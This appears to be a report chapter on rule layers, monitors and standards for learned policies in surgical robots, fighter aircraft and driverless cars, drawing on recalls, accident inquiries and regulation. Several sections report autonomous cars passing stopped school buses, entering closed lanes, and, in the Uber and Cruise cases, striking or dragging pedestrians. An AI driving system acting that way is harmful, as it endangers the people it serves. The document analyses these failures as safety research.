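Soft tissue moves during surgery, so a boundary that doesn't move with it can end up in the wrong place. Suppose a computer draws a boundary 5 millimetres around an artery, and the surgeon then lifts the gallbladder, which pulls the artery 12 millimetres to one side. The artery now lies 7 millimetres outside the boundary. The rule layer would allow a cut through the artery and might forbid a harmless one where the artery used to be. The robot-arm filters that never updated an obstacle's position had the same problem.

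One remedy is a wider boundary, but to cover a 12-millimetre shift it would have to extend 17 millimetres in every direction. In a gallbladder operation, that would probably include the duct that the surgeon needs to cut, so the robot would be safe but unable to perform the operation.

The alternative is to move the boundary with the tissue. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* lists networks that mark safe and dangerous zones in images of gallbladder surgery, and another that predicts how the brain shifts during an operation. Tracking takes time, so the boundary still needs a margin. If breathing moves the tissue at 10 millimetres per second and the image processing takes a fifth of a second, the margin has to grow by 2 millimetres. More seriously, the specification gap returns, because the boundary now depends on a learned model to locate the artery.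 Blood or smoke in front of the camera could make that model wrong when the boundary matters most.

### What surgeons use on patients

Surgeons still control robotic operations in hospitals (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). With the da Vinci, the most established system, the surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the instruments inside the patient follow. The software scales the movements down and filters out tremor, but it does not decide where to cut. Systems for bone and brain surgery automate a little more, but they follow a path that a surgeon has planned for that patient.

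Surgeons used da Vinci robots in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025. They chose nearly every movement themselves, so these procedures provide very little experience with learned policies and cannot show that a policy like *SRT-H* would be safe on the same machine. They may help to train such a policy, since the robot can record the surgeon's movements along with the video.

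## Aircraft and cars in service, and what accident inquiries found

Unlike the da Vinci surgical robot, some fighter aircraft and taxis have spent years in service with software that has overruled pilots or driven with nobody at the wheel. Their service records include situations that were not in any test plan, and after a serious accident investigators often reconstruct the software's decisions second by second.

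### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, is a predictive filter whose only fallback is to roll the wings level and pull up. According to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground. It starts the recovery at the last instant the aircraft can still avoid a collision.

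In an invented example, an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second with its wings banked, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. If it needs one second to roll level and then curves upwards at four times the acceleration of gravity, the recovery uses about 340 metres. If the aircraft is 500 metres above the ground, the computer can wait another 1.3 seconds before starting the recovery.

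Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose and pull out themselves. A computer that acted three seconds earlier would need 715 metres, so it would interrupt a pilot who planned to pull out at 600 metres. Because the designers gave priority to not interfering with pilots, the margin is small. If the map shows a ridge 50 metres too low, the error reduces that margin by 0.4 seconds. The computer cannot avoid a mast that is missing from the map.

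The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that the tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the system could still fail about once in 560 pull-ups under similar conditions. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s carried it, and the Air Force credited it with saving four pilots. Lockheed Martin later counted ten pilots and nine aircraft saved, according to Defence Blog. The total may well have risen since, because Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that the Air Force was still maintaining the system in March 2026.

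These cases are unusually good evidence about the benefit of a single layer. Typically, the pilot is unconscious or distracted, the aircraft is heading for the ground, and the computer pulls it up. Without the computer, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed, so nobody has to infer the benefit from average accident rates.

Auto GCAS, however, overrides a human pilot rather than a learned policy. Its calculation would be the same whatever was flying the aircraft, as in the Simplex argument. But pilots rarely lose consciousness, while a policy rewarded for flying low might approach the limit on every flight. Auto GCAS would then have to act correctly thousands of times, and its record of about ten saves is little evidence that it could. Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, but designers would be unlikely to let a learned policy do so.

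### Learned policies in a fighter aircraft

Learned policies have flown the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA (2023) reports that developers from four organisations flew different algorithms on it, with a safety pilot aboard who could take control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the aircraft flew mock dogfights against F-16s flown by humans in autumn 2023.

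According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the dogfights took place, the Air Force had long prohibited machine learning in flight because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The safety pilots on the X-62A had their own way to disengage the learned policy, and they never needed it during the dogfights. Engineers had also preset fail-safes. According to a DARPA video described by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

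The expert pilots, watching closely on short flights, never used the switch because they saw nothing they had to stop, but this does not show how often the fail-safes corrected the policy. A single correction would mean the policy had nearly learned to stay within the limits by itself, whereas if there were hundreds, the clean record would mainly be evidence that the fail-safes worked. The flights were also spread over several algorithms, so there is less evidence about each.

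### The layer that checks Waymo's driver

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a learned model generates the car's trajectory, or its path over the next moments. A separate onboard layer verifies the trajectory before the car follows it.

To make such checks possible, the model produces a list of objects, their attributes and a map of the road as well as a path. A program can calculate whether the path passes too close to a listed cyclist, but it could not do this with the thousands of unlabelled numbers inside a network. Some rival systems convert sensor data directly into steering commands, which gives a checking layer much less information to check.

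Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not purely a preset rule layer. A proof that relied on a simple, verified switch would not automatically cover it.

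The layer may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In the 2025 description, the part of the model that generates the car's path also generates signals for validating it. If that part overlooks a person lying in the road, both the path and the signals could fail to account for them. Waymo does not explain in either post how it guards against this, how often the layer rejects a path, or what the car does after a rejection.

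Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Thirumalai gave no figures, and Axios points out that the argument favours Waymo over newer competitors.

### What the crash record covers

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million driverless miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares Waymo's rate for each of eleven crash types with a human rate calculated from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. Waymo's cars had 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Human Progress reports reductions of 96% at intersections and 92% for crashes involving pedestrians.

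Waymo did that analysis itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, and their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Because there were only 64 crashes, the true overall reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, allowing for chance alone. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

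Both studies are good evidence that Waymo's whole system crashes less often than human drivers do in these cities. That system includes the learned driver, the checking layer, the lasers and cameras, the maps, the remote staff and Waymo's choice of where to drive.

The service record doesn't show how much each part of the system contributes to safety. Suppose one learned driver proposes ten dangerous paths in a million miles, and its checking layer stops none of them. Another proposes 100 over the same distance, and its layer stops 90. Both fleets follow ten dangerous paths per million miles. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need the log of rejected paths and a simulation of what would have happened if the cars had followed them.

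Crash records also omit rule violations that do not lead to a crash. A car can pass a stopped school bus a hundred times without hitting a child, and its crash rate stays the same.

### The school-bus rule

Drivers in Texas, as in other US states, must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and wait until the signals are off. This rule is as easy to write down as the alarm rule used earlier to explain shields.

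In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke the rule on stopping for school buses. They slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove past while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the cause involved software features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The software could classify a waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car would then drive on to clear the road.

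These features had existed for some time without causing the problem, which appeared only after Waymo released software in August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software more often classified the car as being in the way. The prediction update therefore changed how the car resolved a conflict between two sensible rules.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped. It filed the recall in December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It did not explain why the layer that checks traffic laws allowed the cars to proceed. The rule may have been missing from that layer, or the layer may have received wrong information about the bus.

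Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. In one case a student was still crossing the street. The district also lent Waymo seven buses for a test, and one of its officials said two or three more violations followed. Waymo refused the district's request to suspend service at school times. It believed its cars now handled stopped buses better than human drivers did, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. Even if the cars did better on average, the rule allows no violations.

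On 12 January 2026, a human supervisor's mistake led a Waymo with nobody inside to pass a stopped school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car first stopped correctly for the bus, then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

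The car detected a doubtful case and asked remote staff about it, as methods like KnowNo intend. But it had already stopped and would have stayed stopped after a "Yes", so the answer could only reduce caution, and a "No" removed the last protection. A stricter design would let remote staff add caution but not cancel a stop while the sensors still detect a possible stop arm. Under that design, a car might wait a long time behind a parked bus whose arm had jammed.

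Remote help can also run out when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos blocked streets and the company suspended service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but many sent staff requests for confirmation, and these piled up. A power cut triggers such requests together, which makes them harder to handle than the randomly timed calls considered earlier.

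In November 2026, after the recall, NHTSA began to investigate whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo had installed it. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If the improvement lasts, Waymo took at least four months from the first correction to make its cars consistently obey one clearly written rule in traffic.

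### Floods, road works and police officers

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026 that involved a fixed limit on where or when a car may drive.

| Recall | What the cars did | Cause or circumstances | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | One car drove into deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit | It detected the water but only slowed down | Kept cars away when and where floods were likely, as an interim measure |
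| Freeway construction, July | Drove past ramp closure signs and between cones | Gave other hazards priority, or failed to recognise the construction zone | Recognition, priorities, lower speed, more remote help |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | Entered closed lanes and continued | "Unusual circumstances" | Stopped freeway service while it worked on a remedy |
| Manual traffic control, November | One car collided after following a police officer's directions | Something temporarily hid the officer | Updated the software |

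NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected potentially impassable floodwater but continued at reduced speed. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, but a car can lose control in deep water at any speed. Waymo's interim remedy restricted the conditions in which its cars could operate. This is easier to verify than a better judgement of water depth, but passengers in the affected areas lose the service when it rains.

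The collision at the intersection shows that a state has to include signals that still apply after the sensors stop detecting them. If a lorry drives between a police officer and the car, the officer's signal still applies, but a rule layer that considers only current sensor detections will no longer apply it.

Errors at road works proved harder to correct. After six cars had driven into closed zones in Phoenix in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On one day in May, seven more drove between cones into active construction near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, the wrong priority or a failure to recognise the zone. Engineers can correct a priority in a rule, but a rule about construction zones has no effect if the car doesn't recognise one, which is another example of the specification gap.

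Waymo returned to freeways in late June with new software. In the autumn, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all freeways in the state, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

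This is consistent with the crash statistics. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the closed lanes, and its cars can be much safer than human drivers on average while still breaking rules that a human driver would find obvious. A low average crash rate is therefore weak evidence that the cars are safe for road workers behind a row of cones.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a safety driver was behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the most thorough public inquiry into an accident of this kind.

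The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system recognised a bicycle on a collision course only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second in such an emergency, to prevent violent braking at false alarms. The delay was meant to let the system check the hazard and to give the safety driver time to act. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

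A rough calculation shows how much the rule suppressing braking for one second limited the car's ability to slow down. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 metres in a second and needs about 23 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². The woman was about 21 metres away when the system recognised the danger. Immediate full braking would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 10 miles per hour, if the brakes responded at once. After one second of suppression, fewer than 4 metres remained, and full braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 miles per hour. At the first detection, about 100 metres away, gentle braking would have been enough to stop in time.

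The learned part of the system failed first, when it misclassified the woman. The preset rules then blocked the one action that could still have helped, and left the response to a supervisor who was looking at a phone. The software had no information about whether the supervisor was paying attention. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was in control, removing a safeguard that might not have made the same mistake.

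A fallback like this requires the supervisor to react faster than drivers typically did in the takeover experiments. The alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for even an attentive driver who waited for it. The only real protection was for the driver to watch the road continuously, and less than five months before the crash Uber had reduced its safety drivers from two per car to one, according to Fortune (2019).

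The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road while distracted by the phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers. It recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and that the agency check that their plans include ways to keep drivers attentive. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second suppression and left Volvo's braking system switched on. The company told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

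### San Francisco, 2023

In Tempe, the car braked too little and too late. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped and then moved again when it should have stayed still.

A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the car could not have predicted this. The car braked slightly just before it hit her, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Carrier Management (2024) reports that it could have stayed there, but it carried out a preset manoeuvre meant to move it out of traffic after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

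Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The software was supposed to choose between pulling over and an emergency stop based on the type of collision. It classified this frontal impact as a side impact and so pulled over, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) explains.

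The car also had its own position wrong and had lost track of the woman. Because of the position error, its software did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it kept driving to reach that lane. Most of the woman's body was outside the laser scanner's view, and although a side camera showed her legs throughout, the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

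The preset fallback failed here, although it followed its rule correctly given its inputs. A Simplex fallback works only inside its safe set, and this software could not represent a person trapped under the car. A safer rule would keep the car still when information is missing. If the car hits a pedestrian and then cannot locate her, the rule should treat her as being under the car. Cars following this rule will sometimes block a lane unnecessarily until a person has checked.

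Cruise recalled its 950 driverless cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, also hired by Cruise, examined how the company had dealt with regulators. Its main recommendations were organisational, including new senior leadership, a dedicated team for regulatory matters and a stricter procedure for responding to incidents, according to a summary by Luu.

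### Who records the failures

The worst accidents are too rare for their rates to be measured precisely. Waymo's safety page reports 35 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a 92% reduction. Those figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 38, and with so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 77% to 98%. Deaths are even rarer. Waymo had driven 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires.

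Counts of successes and inquiries into failures each cover only selected cases. The count of Auto GCAS saves does not include the times the system should have acted but didn't. The Tempe and San Francisco inquiries do not show how often Uber's suppression rule prevented a dangerous false stop, or how often Cruise's cars pulled over safely. They are much better evidence of how a layer can fail than of how often it does. An engineer who removed a rule because of one terrible case could make the system worse overall.

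The number of incidents counted also depends on who has a camera. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the school district could count Waymo's violations independently. Road crews have no such record unless somebody happens to film. Claims Journal reports that the IIHS researchers concluded the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

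Companies also write much of the evidence themselves. NHTSA publishes the recall reports quoted here, but Waymo wrote the explanations in them. After the San Francisco accident, the DMV said Cruise had not disclosed that its car moved again after the first impact. According to Cruise, the law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed over 200,000 documents, and found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive regulators. The firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors'.

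Outsiders could judge a checking layer much better if companies released a record of each path it rejected, the rule the path broke and what the car did instead. A car already has to compute all of this to drive, so storing it would cost little. Releasing it would also reveal how often the learned model produces a dangerous path, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the record private.

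## What standards and laws accept as evidence

A company that keeps its test and service records private may still have to show evidence to a certifier or regulator. A law binds everyone who sells in its territory, but a technical standard is voluntary unless a law, an insurer or a customer requires it. Some standards and laws call for proof or tests, others for a human supervisor or a conventional backup, and a few for a written argument that combines several kinds of evidence.

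### Functional safety

Most rules for industrial machines come from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Engineers list the ways a machine could hurt someone and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then give each safety function, such as "stop before reaching a person", a maximum failure rate. Hess and colleagues express the risk as a product of four numbers:

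risk = dangerous actions per hour × chance that one leads to a critical event × chance that nobody and nothing controls the event × chance of severe harm.

Suppose the corridor robot has no rule layer and its learned policy drives too fast once in 100 hours. Somebody is in the way one time in ten and fails to step aside half the time, and one collision in twenty causes a severe injury. The product is one severe injury in 40,000 hours. If the hospital accepts only one in 10 million hours, the risk is 250 times too high. (These figures are invented.)

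Engineers could retrain the policy until it drives too fast only once in 25,000 hours. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need 75,000 hours of faultless driving to show this, and they would have to start again after the next retraining. A rule layer that fails in at most one critical event in 250 would reduce the risk by the same amount, and 750 staged events without a failure would show it. This is the main reason engineers put the safety function in a separate layer.

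The calculation still relies on the estimate that the policy drives too fast once in 100 hours. If a new version does so ten times as often, the risk is ten times as high. Engineers can leave the policy out of the argument only by assuming that it is always dangerous. The layer may then fail dangerously no more than once in 10 million hours.

Simple hardware can meet such a target. Suppose two computers each check the robot's speed, each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a daily self-test finds any failure. If the failures are independent, both computers fail on the same day about once in 400 million hours. If 1% of failures hit both at once, for example through a power surge, both fail about once in 10 million hours. Duplicating a learned policy doesn't reduce failures in this way, because two copies of a network make the same mistake when they receive the same image.

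Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, mainly governs how engineers specify, write, review and test it. Hess and colleagues note that the standard recommends formal methods, especially at higher safety levels. Reviewers can check ordinary code line by line, but they cannot check a trained network this way. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels.

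A safety filter mainly reduces the third number in the formula. Hess and colleagues explain that this number would reach zero only with a perfect model and perfect sensors. Someone must also identify the hazards before designing the filter. Proving that a safe set is correct can take as much work as validating the controller, and the survey leaves open whether filters reduce the total certification effort.

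Machines can also do harm when no component has failed. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, therefore requires manufacturers to look for hazards that arise because the intended behaviour is inadequate. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco, for example, pulled over as its programmers intended, and no calculation of component failures would have revealed the danger.

### Robots and road vehicles

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, follows the functional-safety model. Its 2025 revision has one part for robot makers and one for companies that install robots. A common requirement for robot safety functions is performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A single robot would need about 340 years of testing to show this, so engineers calculate the failure rate from the known rates of simple parts. The program that tells the robot what to do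 doesn't need this rating if a rated safety function limits the robot's movements. A learned policy can replace the program under the same condition.

Leaving a learned policy uncertified works well when cutting the power makes the robot safe. A humanoid that loses power falls over and may land on someone. In 2025 ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. A humanoid could crouch before switching off, but it needs its balance controller for that. If that controller is a trained network, the fallback also depends on a learned policy, which removes the usual reason for leaving such policies uncertified.

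ISO/PAS 8800 requires car manufacturers to provide both evidence about the learned component, including its training data, and logic that keeps the component within preset limits, possibly with a backup that uses no AI. Hess and colleagues point out that the document adds to the testing burden.

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, centres on the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The standard does not require a set number of test miles. The developer chooses the evidence, explains why it is sufficient, and has an independent assessor examine the argument.

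A safety case for the corridor robot might start from the claim that the robot never moves to within half a metre of a person on a particular ward. That claim would rest on four others, each with its own evidence:

- the rule layer calculates the stopping distance correctly (a computer proof);
- the brakes are as strong as the proof assumes (monthly measurements);
- the scanner detects people in every likely posture (3,000 trials without a miss);
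- staff keep the robot away from wet floors (training records and spot checks).

Setting out the argument this way lets an assessor see which parts to question. The proof is exact, but 3,000 trials are still consistent with the scanner missing one person in 1,000, and they provide no evidence about whether it would detect a patient lying on the floor if nobody tested that posture. UL 4600 makes such omissions less likely by including long lists of hazards that developers must either address or justify leaving out. Developers must also track measurements that would show an assumption failing in service, such as how often the scanner detects someone late.

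This flexibility lets a developer who writes the argument and selects the evidence build a persuasive case despite a weak point, so the assessment depends heavily on the assessor's skill and independence.

### Aircraft

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance, describes a Simplex design for aircraft, in which a monitor can switch control from a complex controller, such as a learned policy, to a fallback. The strictest evidence is needed for the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

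The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence about the learned model itself. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers have to show that the data represent the operating conditions, that the trained model performs well on data not used to train it, and that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they tested. EASA calls this learning assurance. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed rules based on this work.

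A system can combine the two approaches. Run-time assurance works well for limits that instruments can measure, such as minimum height. It is less useful for a network that recognises a runway in camera images, because a monitor would need another reliable way to find the runway.

### Medical devices and retrained models

In December 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a device class for software that calculates insulin doses and commands a separate pump. Manufacturers must supply clinical data that represent the intended users, test whether people can operate the system safely, secure its communications and keep a log of critical events. The class covers both hand-written and learned algorithms, so manufacturers must supply clinical evidence even for a system with a dose cap.

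Clinical evidence applies to the version of the model that patients used. If the manufacturer retrains the model, a verifier can rerun a proof about the network, perhaps overnight, but repeating a trial takes months. Requiring a new trial after every update would discourage manufacturers from correcting a model's mistakes, but never requiring one would let them sell a policy that nobody had tested on patients.

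The American compromise is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the manufacturer describes the expected changes and its retraining strategy when it first applies for approval. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one. FDA guidance also calls for a test protocol and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. A plan for an insulin model might allow retraining on data from more patients, as long as the new version performs at least as well on a fixed set of test cases and never recommends more insulin than the old one when glucose is low.

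Such a plan depends on its tests, which become less reliable with repeated use. If a test wrongly passes 5% of dangerous versions and a manufacturer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming independent results. Using fresh test data for each round and recording the failed versions would reduce this problem.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. These duties were to apply to such products from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because the supporting standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for other listed uses, such as recruitment.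 According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed, even if the standards are still missing.

A device model already on sale before the deadline is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. A manufacturer could therefore sell the same insulin pump with a learned policy for years without meeting them. If regulators treat retraining as a significant change, the exemption will also give the manufacturer a reason not to replace a poor policy with a better one.

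According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight require manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, override their output and bring them to a halt "in a safe state". Manufacturers must also enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias.

These duties fit some machines better than others. A pump wearer cannot review every dose or undo one by pressing "stop". The article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which allows for such differences but also makes compliance hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when a supervisor recognises automation bias well enough.

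Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it requires awareness of the bias without directly regulating the risk, and that it places this duty on the system's developer. The organisation that uses the system controls other causes of the bias, such as workload, but has only a general duty to appoint competent supervisors. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could prove automation bias in many cases, because the right decision is often unknown. This objection is weaker for robots with measurable constraints, because investigators can measure whether a robot came within half a metre of someone.

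*Machinery.* The 2026 amendment removed machinery, including factory and delivery robots, from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* (2026) reports that these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to a Commission notice, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so it may lack these requirements for about 18 months.

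In the meantime, it requires a machine whose behaviour evolves to stay within its defined task and movement space. The machine's safety software must record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area around it. A remote assistant who answers a question about what the machine's cameras show, as in Waymo's school-bus case, would have a much wider role.

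Under the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function need an independent assessment. On a plain reading, this requirement does not cover a learned policy that only proposes movements if a conventional rule layer ensures safety. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to choose that design, since they can often declare conformity themselves.

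The boundary is unclear, however, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" (Intertek, 2025). Intertek, a testing company, argues that the term covers trained models even after they have stopped learning. If it covered only models that learn in use, a frozen network could detect people for an emergency stop without an independent assessment, although its errors would be just as dangerous. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from an EU expert group on machinery, show that an official guide was still in preparation in April.

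Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that those who modify a machine after sale will have to assess the risk. A hospital could take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it retrains its delivery robot in a way the manufacturer did not plan and this makes the robot more dangerous.

| Document | Scope | Main evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety functions | Calculated failure rates, controlled development, tests, some proof | Second edition 2010 |
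| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Rated safety functions, tests | Revised 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Data and tests, preset limits, possibly a conventional backup | 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Written safety case, independent assessment | 2020, third edition 2023 |
| ASTM F3269 | Aircraft with complex functions | Verified monitor and conventional backup | 2017, revised 2021 |
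| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Data and tests of the learned model | 2024, rules proposed 2025 |
| FDA insulin controller class | Insulin-dosing software | Clinical data, user tests, event log | 2019 |
| FDA change control plans | Medical devices that change after approval | Advance plan with tests for each change | In law since 2022 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, including some medical devices | Human supervisor able to override and stop | 2 August 2028 for products |
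| Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Risk assessment, independent assessment of some learned safety functions | 20 January 2027 |

### The dispute over responsibility

Supporters of the rule-layer approach have the better argument where engineers can state the constraint as a formula and measure everything in it. Evidence about a policy's training data adds little to a sound proof that a robot will stop in time whatever the policy proposes, and that evidence goes out of date sooner than the proof.

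Many hazards do not meet that condition. A surgical robot may clip the wrong duct without crossing any boundary set in its rule layer, and only evidence about how well the learned model recognises ducts bears on that mistake. The functional-safety calculation is another reason to study the policy, because the risk depends on how often the policy proposes dangerous actions unless the rule layer is reliable enough to withstand them constantly.

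European trade unions want stricter checks on learned systems to protect workers. CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’* describes how the European Trade Union Confederation defended independent assessment when AI performs a safety function, while some industry associations wanted to postpone it. The union federation industriAll Europe warns that the 2026 amendment could let some high-impact machines escape stricter oversight just as humanoids enter workplaces. Machinery makers had argued that two overlapping laws would burden them without making anyone safer. Whether protection has fallen depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out.

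Critics of human oversight worry that a supervisor may serve mainly as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the legal consequences of a crash and protect the company behind the machine. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

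Surgeons face a similar risk. Hashimoto and colleagues report that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who relied on faulty software. Developers can be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn of its limits, though supply contracts may shift some of that risk to the hospital. Hospitals can also be liable for adopting software carelessly. In a survey of the public, doctors who rejected an AI system's recommendation to depart from standard care were no safer from blame if the patient was harmed.

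The policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems, because people often cannot do the job the rules give them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes Green's alternative, in which an institution must justify and evaluate a system and submit it to democratic review before using it. For a robot, this review could include the share of planted errors that supervisors catch at their normal workload, since a supervisor's presence alone is weak evidence of safety.

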